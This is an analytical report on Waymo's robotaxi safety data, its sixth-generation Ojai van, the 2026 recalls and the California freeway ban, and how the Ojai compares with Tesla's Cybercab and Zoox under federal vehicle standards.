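Waymo's researchers choose the methods and write most of the studies of its safety record. The company publishes the data behind its safety page so that others can repeat the analysis, and the IIHS study supports Waymo's main conclusion. But even the IIHS researchers relied on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions, and two of them had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

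The crash descriptions sometimes omit injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify reports from all the robotaxi operators. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, 18 looked too minor to report to the police because the description never mentioned the injury. Similar omissions could make Waymo look slightly better in the IIHS study, although the study counted every doubtful case, which partly offsets this.

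Jang also avoided needing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. That fits Waymo's results, though the mix alone can't show whether robotaxis crash less often.

#### The human benchmark

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury-crash rates for human drivers almost match those of the IIHS in Phoenix (1.33 per million miles in both benchmarks) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73). In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is 4.56, compared with 1.27 for the IIHS. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

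San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes Waymo expects from human drivers, so this difference affects the overall result. With the IIHS rate for San Francisco, again adjusted for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71 percent. The IIHS rate is probably too low for dense city streets, but the conclusion holds without Waymo's San Francisco benchmark.

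ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* raised another complaint, that the average human driver's car may be old and lack modern safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed this with insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap, but Waymo took part in this study too.

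The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is reasonable for judging whether Waymo improves on today's traffic. Beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, and Teoh and colleagues warn that outperforming the average human does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

#### Easier roads and empty cars

Analysts cited by Quartz noted that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore do more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Waymo's location adjustment doesn't account for speed limits or time of day. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, so some of its driving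 may be harder than average.

Driving more miles won't fix this kind of mismatch. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the validity of such comparisons depends on the benchmark, geography and operating conditions.

Freeways don't bias the result much, because both Waymo and the IIHS exclude them from the human benchmark. But this also means the record provides very little evidence about how safely Waymo drives on freeways.

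Empty cars are a more serious complication. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside to be hurt. A smaller share of driverless crashes than human crashes cause injury, and Jang estimated that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of that difference. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag point is persuasive because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent.

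### Waymo's case for releasing the sixth generation

When Waymo began driverless trips in the Ojai in February, it described the sixth-generation system as the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles. It said it could rearrange the sensors and adapt the same AI to different vehicles. In its California application for the Ojai, Waymo cited its fleet-wide safety record.

Some outside evidence suggests that the Ojai and the Jaguar share software. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a federal filing, lists the automated driving system (ADS) in a driverless Ojai as "6th Generation ADS, Version 11". A Jaguar report submitted the same month lists "5th Generation ADS, Version 11". The matching version numbers fit Waymo's account but don't show how much of the software is identical.

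Besides relying on shared software, Waymo tests new hardware, first as separate components and then as a complete system, on closed tracks, in simulation and on public roads. By August 2024, the sixth-generation system had driven thousands of real miles and millions of simulated ones. Automotive Dive reported at the time that sharing what the fleet had learned could halve the time needed to remove safety drivers.

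Before releasing a new combination of hardware and software, Waymo checks it against its own safety criteria. It then sets out the evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. In Waymo's view, the crash record helps confirm that this process works. This is a better argument than assuming the Jaguar's 82 percent applies directly to the van, but outsiders can't fully check it. Waymo's February announcement included no crash rate or test results for the sixth generation.

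### What could weaken the argument?

The Ojai has fewer cameras than the Jaguar, and they are in different positions, so the software receives different information. A neural network that recognises cyclists well in the Jaguar's images may make new mistakes with the Ojai's. Retraining and simulation should catch many of these mistakes.

The van also has its own weight, brakes, tyres and turning behaviour. If the software slightly overestimates how quickly the Ojai can stop, it may leave too little room even after detecting a hazard correctly. Injury rates also depend on how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. The Jaguar's record can't show how well the Ojai's pillarless body protects its riders in a side impact, or how badly its front end would injure a pedestrian.

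Waymo is expanding to new places at the same time as it changes vehicles. The cities in its crash analysis get little or no snow, while the Ojai already serves snowy Denver. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new places.

Waymo's previous change of vehicle, from the Pacifica to the Jaguar, offers little guidance because the company had driven fewer than a million driverless miles by the end of 2022, too few to usefully compare the two. A fault in shared software can also affect both vehicles. NHTSA distinguishes between the generations. When it opened an investigation in January 2026, it identified the product as the "5th Generation ADS" (NHTSA, 2026).

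Still, the Ojai's injury-crash rate would have to be more than five times the current fleet's to reach Waymo's human benchmark, or more than three times with the lower San Francisco rate. Much of Waymo's advantage presumably comes from obeying speed limits, watching in every direction and never driving drunk, none of which depends on the Jaguar. A moderate decline in safety compared with the Jaguar is much more plausible than one that large, but it would also be much harder to detect.

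### How many miles would the Ojai need?

Waymo's cars averaged roughly 1,000 miles a week each in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the hundred or so Ojais in service by May would have driven about a million of the 271.3 million miles in the current record.

The first three rows below assume that the Ojai's crash rates match those on Waymo's safety page. The fatal-crash row assumes a rate 80 percent below that of human drivers. At each mileage, the Ojai would have about an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

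| What the data would show | Miles needed | With 300 vans | With 3,000 vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than humans | 2 million | 7 weeks | Under a week |
| Fewer airbag crashes than humans | 5 million | 17 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than humans | 18 million | 60 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Fewer fatal crashes than humans | 330 million | 21 years | 2 years |
| An injury-crash rate twice the Jaguar's | 18 million | 60 weeks | 6 weeks |
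| An injury-crash rate 50% above the Jaguar's | 75 million | 5 years | 6 months |

If the 300 Ojais in service in August matched the fleet's average mileage, they had driven more than 4 million miles by early December. That is probably enough for a first comparison with human drivers on injury crashes, but far too little to tell whether the Ojai is somewhat less safe than the Jaguar. The comparison with the Jaguar is more useful for judging whether Waymo's record carries over.

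These are rough estimates. The benchmark would change with the mix of cities, and a result based on two or three crashes would have a very wide confidence interval.

### Can outsiders separate Ojai crashes from Jaguar crashes?

Researchers can identify the Ojai's crashes in NHTSA's crash reports, which name the vehicle model and list the Ojai as the "2025 Zeekr RT". Waymo's safety page also lists the report numbers it used and the outcome of each crash, so researchers can match Waymo's injury crashes to a model.

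The model name identifies the vehicle more reliably than the software label, since one report submitted in February 2026 lists a Zeekr RT with the fifth-generation system. Researchers also need to check who was driving. In a May crash in Los Angeles, a test driver had switched the Ojai to manual control before hitting a pickup truck, so that crash doesn't belong in a driverless crash rate. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

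Outsiders can count the Ojai's reported crashes, but they can only guess at its crash rate until Waymo releases the van's mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by location but not by vehicle model, and federal rules don't require it to report mileage at all.

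## What went wrong in 2026, and what did regulators do?

Waymo's main problems in 2026 involved flooded roads, freeway roadworks and stopped school buses. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The ban applies to the Ojai, and a May recall over flooding covers its driving system. The other driving-system recalls concern the fifth generation, which the Jaguars use.

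| Date | Problem | Vehicle or system | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Airbag and warning-light faults | Ojai base vehicle | Four recalls by Zeekr |
| January 2026 | Crash into parked cars, Echo Park | Ojai, with a person driving | Crash report to California |
| January 2026 | Child struck, Santa Monica | Fifth generation | NHTSA investigation |
| April–May 2026 | Driving into floods | Fifth and sixth generations | Recall |
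| April–May 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Fifth generation | Recall |
| November 2026 | Passing stopped school buses after a 2025 fix | Fifth generation | NHTSA query into the fix |
| November 2026 | Entering a freeway closure; trying to pass police | Model not reported | DMV freeway ban |

In a recall, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it on every affected vehicle. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can often fix the defect by updating their software remotely.

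### Zeekr's recalls of early 2025

Zeekr corrected the faults in the van itself before any customer rode in it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, so Zeekr had to test the van and report any failures. By January 8, 2025, it had built 30 vans for the United States. One arrived on January 27, and Zeekr kept the other 29 at the factory in China.

The van has had four recalls, over the seat rail, software, rear-pillar parts and a tyre-pressure warning. Accounts of its history usually leave out the tyre-pressure recall.

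The seat-rail recall concerned the front passenger seat, which Ojai riders can use. On January 9, 2025, Zeekr ran a frontal crash test at 40 km/h (25 mph) and a 30-degree angle, with an unbelted dummy. The dummy moved towards the windscreen pillar, and its head hit the wrong part of the curtain airbag, which pushed a measure of neck injury above the legal limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-068* (2025), Zeekr's interim fix was a stop in the rail that cut the seat's travel from 300 mm to 50 mm. Justia's *ZEEKR RT 2025* dates the repair of the one van in America to February 23, 2025.

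Zeekr promised a final correction but did not describe it. Later vans were to receive either version, so those now in service may have a different seat arrangement.

A software bug made the sensor that weighs the occupant of the passenger seat report an internal fault, so the airbag controller switched off the passenger airbag. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-067* (2025) lists new sensor software as Zeekr's remedy.

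At the rear, the curtain airbag caught on the trim of the C-pillar, the post behind the back doors, and did not fully cover the side window. A passenger could be thrown out in a rollover or side impact. Zeekr reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-066* (2025) that it had added chutes at the pillar. The company had seen the airbag catch in a test on December 6, 2024, ten days before series production began, but did not classify the problem as a failure to comply until January 31, 2025.

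The dummies' injury readings in that test stayed within the legal limits for a side impact despite the airbag problem, which also provides a little evidence about the safety of the Ojai's pillarless sides.

The fourth recall was minor. The light that signals a fault in the tyre-pressure system flashed for 57 or 58 seconds, but the standard requires at least 60, and the owner's manual lacked a required sentence. Zeekr extended the flashing to 70 seconds and added a leaflet, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-063* (2025).

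### Two crashes in January 2026

On January 25, 2026, an Ojai ran into several parked cars in Echo Park, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Waymo said a specialist was driving the van manually. If so, the crash is not evidence of a fault in the Waymo Driver, though either the specialist or the van itself could have been to blame.

The same month, a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation into the fifth-generation system.

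### Flooded roads in April and May

On April 20, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it away, though nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems of both generations, every one Waymo had in a vehicle capable of driverless operation. This included the Ojai, which was carrying only employees at the time. Waymo did not specify which generation of the system the San Antonio car had.

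On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced a temporary remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on May 6.

The temporary measures failed within weeks. On May 20, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded intersection in Atlanta and got stuck for about an hour. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare for bad weather, but Carscoops reports that the company told TechCrunch the water had risen before the service issued one. That explanation is believable, but it shows the weakness of relying on alerts, since the cars also have to stop for floodwater that arrives before an alert does.

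Waymo had already paused service in San Antonio. By May 21, it had also suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*), and it soon did the same in Nashville (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*). NHTSA said it was in contact with Waymo about the Atlanta incident and would act if necessary (EVWire).

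A week later, Waymo announced public Ojai rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, none of which was on the list of cities with suspended service. Six months later, it was still taking cars off the road because of water, and it suspended its Bay Area service ahead of storms and high tides.

### Freeway construction zones, April to July

Waymo's problems with roadworks began in Phoenix, where its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones in six events on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

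On the evening of May 18, seven Waymos drove between closure cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A rider, Elliot Slade, posted that his car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. SFist (2026) quoted him as saying he "felt utterly helpless". This is one frightened passenger's account, but it fits the defect Waymo later reported.

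In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons for the cars' behaviour. Some may not have recognised the construction zone. Others may have given too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard, and so treated a gap between cones as the safer choice.

On May 21, Waymo stopped all freeway rides in the United States. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the pause affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo decided on June 8 to issue a recall and began updating its cars on June 16.

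The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones, its information about planned closures and the help remote staff could give.

The recall covered 3,871 systems, all fifth-generation. Waymo defined the recalled group as the systems capable of driverless freeway operation and wrote that its other systems lacked that capability. The sixth-generation Ojai was therefore excluded because it was not yet driving on freeways without a person at the wheel, and its exclusion does not show that it handles roadworks better.

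Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25, but riders apparently waited another month. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29, and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on July 30 that Bay Area freeway trips were still expected "in the coming days". The cars that returned in June may have been testing or carrying employees.

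### Did the school-bus fix work?

On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall had fixed how Waymo vehicles respond to school buses stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Other traffic must stop for these buses so that children can cross. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

The earlier recall, in December 2025, covered more than 3,000 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. Waymo's cars would stop or slow for a school bus, then drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

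Waymo said it had finished updating the software by November 17, 2025. NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it identified happened after that date.

That is a serious finding, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. Waymo's fleet grew after the update, so more cars could encounter school buses, and NHTSA did not publish the total number of incidents. In its defence, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Its cars may still have committed violations, because police do not see or cite every one.

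The query has not reached a conclusion. If NHTSA decides that the fix was inadequate, it can press Waymo for another recall.

### The freeway incidents of November 5 and 6

On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The June software was supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, often so crews can clear the road ahead. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

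The June update may not have covered the situation on Interstate 280. Waymo had said the update improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and reports of the Interstate 280 incident do not mention a construction zone.

Reports do not identify the model of any of the four cars. They were more likely to be Jaguars, because Jaguars made up most of the fleet and had been driving on freeways for longer.

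### The DMV's order

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways on November 11. The ban became public on November 17, which some accounts give as the date of the order. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety." He said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were at work.

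The department also considered earlier attempts to solve the problem. Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 incidents.

The DMV has this power because it issues the permits that driverless cars need. The November order restricted Waymo's deployment permit, which covers its public service, and its driverless-testing permit. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

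The department could have gone further. The California State Assembly noted that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, lost both its deployment and driverless-testing permits. The Waymo order is narrower and leaves most of the company's California business running.

On April 28, 2026, California also approved rules that let police cite a company for traffic violations by its driverless cars and let emergency officials electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Such an order could help at a long closure but would be less useful in a traffic break, because the closed area moves along the road with the patrol cars.

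### Waymo's response

Waymo also paused its freeway service outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had been offering driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it had stopped them temporarily "to evaluate our performance" and was working with California officials on resuming them.

Waymo's spokesperson also stressed that the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. This only partly answers the DMV's concern about the danger to construction workers when cars enter a closed lane. In the statement, Waymo did not address the Interstate 280 incident or explain why the June fix failed.

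Waymo's recall report lists six events in Phoenix and seven cars in the Bay Area within about five weeks, before the three cars near Burlingame. That makes it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes, reported by Potter, as "largely isolated incidents".

The update may still have helped. The DMV cited only one entry into a construction closure after the cars returned to freeways in the summer, compared with at least 13 in April and May. But Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods, so the rates can't be compared. The overall crash figures don't help either, because they leave out cars that enter a work zone without hitting anything.

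### What must Waymo do to return?

Before driverless freeway trips can resume in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV will then review the corrective measures, and it can keep the ban if it still finds deficiencies.

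The conditions cover more than the construction-zone problem. They also require the cars to respond properly to police and other emergency vehicles, so another update that only improved cone recognition would not be enough. The DMV has not announced a mileage requirement, a pass mark or a deadline.

As of early December 2026, there is no report that the DMV has lifted the ban or that Waymo has resumed driverless freeway trips in another state. After the May pause, riders waited about ten weeks. A similar wait from November 11 would end in late January 2027, but that is only a rough guide because the earlier update proved insufficient and the DMV now makes the decision in California.

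### What do these failures have in common?

Floods, cones, traffic breaks and stopped school buses temporarily change where a car may go, and a detailed map can't show most of them in advance. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described the real world's unpredictability as an obstacle to the spread of robotaxis. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* gave another example, San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, when Waymo had to withdraw cars that could not cope without working traffic signals.

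These situations are rare for any one driver, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will encounter them regularly. School buses are common, since they stop on the same streets every school day. They are difficult because the right of way changes when their lights start flashing and changes back when the flashing stops.

Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. The San Antonio car detected the water and kept going. The cars that passed school buses had often stopped for them first. Waymo thought some cars in construction zones might have ranked the hazards wrongly. These were mistakes in deciding what to do, so the Ojai's newer cameras and lidar would not necessarily have prevented them. If the Ojai shares much of its software with the previous generation, as Waymo's account suggests, it could make similar mistakes.

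Because Waymo's cars share software, several can make the same mistake in the same place, whereas a human driver who misreads a set of cones usually does so alone. Seven Waymo cars entered the Bay Area work zones on one day in May, and three entered the closure near Burlingame. Shared software also lets one successful correction reach the whole fleet, but incidents continued after Waymo's first fixes for floods, construction zones and school buses.

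Waymo's quickest response has been to keep cars away from known hazards. This works well for scheduled roadworks but less well for flash floods or traffic breaks, which can begin without notice.

### Longer trips and a smaller practical range

Without freeways, long trips across Waymo's service area become much slower, though the area itself stays the same. At illustrative average speeds of 55 mph on freeways and 25 mph on surface streets, a 25-mile trip, about the distance from Anaheim to downtown Los Angeles, takes 27 minutes by freeway and an hour without it. Heavy freeway traffic would narrow the gap. Short trips within a neighbourhood hardly change.

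The Los Angeles service could lose the most because it now extends to Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine. Many customers travelling between those places will probably choose a car with a human driver. Slower trips also keep each robotaxi busy for longer, so the same fleet can provide fewer rides.

Before the November pause, Waymo had freeway service in all three cities where the Ojai made its public debut, but not in the four cities it added in September. San Diego can't get freeway service while the California order remains in force.

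## How does the Ojai compare with Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi?

The Ojai is the most conventional of the three vehicles and the only one with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Waymo gives up a passenger seat to keep those controls, but no federal exemption limits how many Ojais it can put on the road. Zoox may deploy only 2,500 vehicles a year, and federal regulators are investigating Tesla's claim that the Cybercab needs no exemption.

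### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a small two-seater with doors that open upwards. Paid rides began in Austin on September 3, 2026, when Tesla sent out dozens of the gold-coloured cars, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Passengers cannot take control in an emergency.

Tesla builds the Cybercab in Austin. In October, every one it built was still going into the company's own fleet, as Potter reported in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. The following month, Tesla let invited customers order one for $29,990 before tax. According to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, the owner must also pay $299 a month after the first month, and the car drives itself only inside Tesla's service areas. At today's prices, the car and subscription together cost about $65,600 over ten years.

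Tesla's robotaxi service also uses the Model Y, an ordinary electric SUV, so figures for the service don't always describe the Cybercab.

### The Zoox robotaxi

Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020 for $1.2 billion, runs a box-shaped electric vehicle that drives equally well in either direction. It has sliding doors on both sides and seats four passengers in two rows that face each other.

Zoox opened a free service in Las Vegas in September 2025 and another in San Francisco that November. It has charged for rides in Las Vegas since August 10, 2026, and customers there have also been able to book through Uber since November 16. Its San Francisco rides remain free, with a waiting list. InsideEVs reported in July that Zoox still needed permits from the DMV and the CPUC to run a paid service in California.

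### The three vehicles side by side

| | Ojai | Cybercab | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats for riders | 4, facing forward | 2, facing forward | 4, facing inward |
| Doors | Sliding, both sides | 2, opening upwards | Sliding, both sides |
| Steering wheel and pedals | Yes, off-limits to riders | No | No |
| Sensors | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars, microphones | Cameras, without lidar or radar | Cameras, lidar, radar, thermal cameras |
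| Built in | Ningbo, China; finished in Mesa, Arizona | Austin, Texas | Near Silicon Valley, California |
| Cost or price | About $97,000–$111,000, estimated cost (August 2026 inputs) | $29,990 plus $299 a month, price to buyers (November 2026) | Not published |
| Vehicles | About 300 in service (August 2026); 102 at one depot (October 7) | Over 1,000 in Texas, by Tesla's count (December 3) | 105 (August 5) |
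| Cities with public rides | At least six, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (October 2026) | Austin since September 3, then Dallas | Las Vegas and San Francisco (November 2026) |
| Person supervising on board | No | No | No |
| Fares | Paid since August 19 | Paid since September 3 | Paid in Las Vegas since August 10; free in San Francisco |
| Wheelchair access | Riders must leave their wheelchair | No ramp reported | No ramp reported |

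The two figures in the cost row measure different things, so they don't show that a Cybercab is a third as expensive as an Ojai. The Ojai figure is an outside estimate of what Waymo spends on each van, including the tariff. The Cybercab figure is what Tesla charges a customer, and Tesla could sell the car below cost and recover the difference from subscriptions. A fair comparison would need Tesla's production cost, which Tesla has not published. The Cybercab is still very likely the cheaper vehicle, because it is smaller, has fewer sensors and carries no import tariff.

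The vehicle counts are also rough. NHTSA estimated 1,000 Cybercabs in September, then gave the same number in October for Tesla's Model Y robotaxis and Cybercabs together. Neither figure shows how fast Tesla is building Cybercabs. The best production figure for the Ojai is the podcast estimate of about 250 vehicles a month at Mesa, and that number may include Jaguars.

### How US law treats a car without controls

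In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's federal safety standards. The agency can check afterwards, but the government doesn't approve designs before the cars go on sale.

Many of those standards are written for cars with a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control, and the visibility standard requires mirrors. A company that leaves these parts out can either argue that the requirements don't apply to a car that nobody drives or ask for an exemption.

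Automakers usually seek an exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations. NHTSA describes it as a way to sell a limited number of non-compliant vehicles temporarily, mainly to test new technology. The limit is 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. General Motors' Cruise sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never got it.

Zoox has tried both options. In July 2022 it certified that its robotaxi met every standard, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had certified the vehicles in good faith, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that even driverless vehicles must have hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. NHTSA closed the case in August 2025 by giving Zoox a narrower exemption for demonstrations. It covered only individually listed vehicles, and Zoox could not charge for rides.

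### What Zoox received in July 2026

Zoox then applied for permission to operate commercially, and NHTSA (2026) invited public comments on the application until April 10. The agency granted it on July 30. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, which NHTSA (2026) lists:

- windscreen defrosting
- windscreen wiping and washing
- lamps and reflectors
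- rear visibility
- brakes
- protection of occupants who hit the interior
- window glass
- occupant protection in crashes

None of the eight is a steering standard. The missing brake pedal, mirrors and wipers seem to cause more legal difficulty than the missing steering wheel, although the wheel gets most of the attention.

To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. That comparison concerns the vehicle's equipment. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of whether it can stop in the same distance as a car with a brake pedal. NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for the software that replaces the driver and no authority to demand a higher level of safety from it when deciding on an exemption. The approval is therefore weak evidence about how safely Zoox's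 vehicle drives, though it is good evidence about the brakes and lights.

NHTSA attached conditions that partly make up for this. It will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox must give the agency extra information on crashes and inappropriate stops, keep all its remote operators in the United States and not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can also withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

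Reports disagree on how many vehicles Zoox may deploy. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) gives a limit of 2,500 over two years. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, InsideEVs and Axios give 2,500 a year, which matches the legal limit. Zoox had 105 vehicles in August, far below either limit. The limit would matter if Amazon reached its goal of making as many as 10,000 vehicles a year.

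### Tesla's argument that it needs no exemption

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards and did not ask for an exemption. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) connects this to Elon Musk's plan to build millions of the cars. At Musk's long-term goal of one Cybercab every ten seconds, Tesla would reach an exemption's yearly limit of 2,500 cars in about seven hours. An exemption on Zoox's terms would also stop Tesla from selling the car to private owners.

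NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day paid rides began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply. A week later, it issued a Special Order, a legal demand for sworn answers to 21 requests. Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026) reports that Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully.

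Lambert gave Tesla's deadline as September 30. *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave it as October 30, so NHTSA may have granted an extension. Tesla had replied by November 6, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version of the reply contained no information, so outsiders can't assess Tesla's legal reasoning. As of early December, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

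Tesla would probably argue that requiring mirrors and a brake pedal in a car with no driver would make nobody safer, since mirrors are there to help a driver see behind the car and the pedal is there for a driver to stop it.

That argument is persuasive as policy, but it has a serious weakness as a reading of the current rules, because Zoox made much the same argument and NHTSA did not accept it. NHTSA also proposed a rule in June 2026 to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, and that rule was still pending when the agency approved Zoox. NHTSA would have had less reason to propose the rule if the existing standard already allowed such vehicles.

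Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because NHTSA put on record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. He is probably right that this protects Tesla from a challenge to its camera-only system during certification. NHTSA's statement doesn't help Tesla with the brake pedal, which is a matter of equipment rather than driving performance.

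Tesla may only need to wait for NHTSA to change its rules. If the agency adopts the brake-pedal rule, part of the dispute would disappear for new cars. NHTSA also plans to let its administrator apply exemptions to vehicles built before the company received one, which could cover the Cybercabs already on the road. But until NHTSA decides, Tesla is expanding a fleet that it might have to withdraw, and it can't fix the missing pedals with a software update.

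### What the steering wheel gives Waymo

Waymo avoids this dispute because the Ojai has the controls that the standards require. Zeekr had to correct faults in the airbags and a warning light, but these were ordinary, fixable failures to meet the standards.

The controls also let a test driver take over while Waymo prepares for a new city, and let a roadside crew drive a stranded van away. Tesla has no such option with the Cybercab in its normal form. Musk told shareholders on December 3 that staff move stuck cars remotely and that software to let owners do this was unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls, wording that does not rule out removable ones, and Potter mentions scrutiny of a hidden joystick.

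Waymo is also not subject to the conditions that NHTSA placed on Zoox. Some of Waymo's remote assistance agents work abroad, which an exemption like Zoox's might not allow.

If Waymo removed the steering wheel to fit a fifth rider, the 2,500-vehicle limit could apply to the Ojai under current rules. Waymo wants to add about 16,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, so the extra seat would not be worth the limit unless NHTSA changes the standards first.

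### Are cameras enough?

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox combine them with lidar and radar. The companies disagree about whether a car needs other sensors if its cameras capture the road well enough.

The best argument for cameras alone is that people drive by sight, and engineers designed roads for that, with visual signs, signals and lane markings. Software that can interpret a busy junction from video has already solved the hardest part of the problem, and it can estimate distance by comparing several views or successive frames. Extra sensors add cost, and when they disagree with the cameras, the software has to work out which is wrong.

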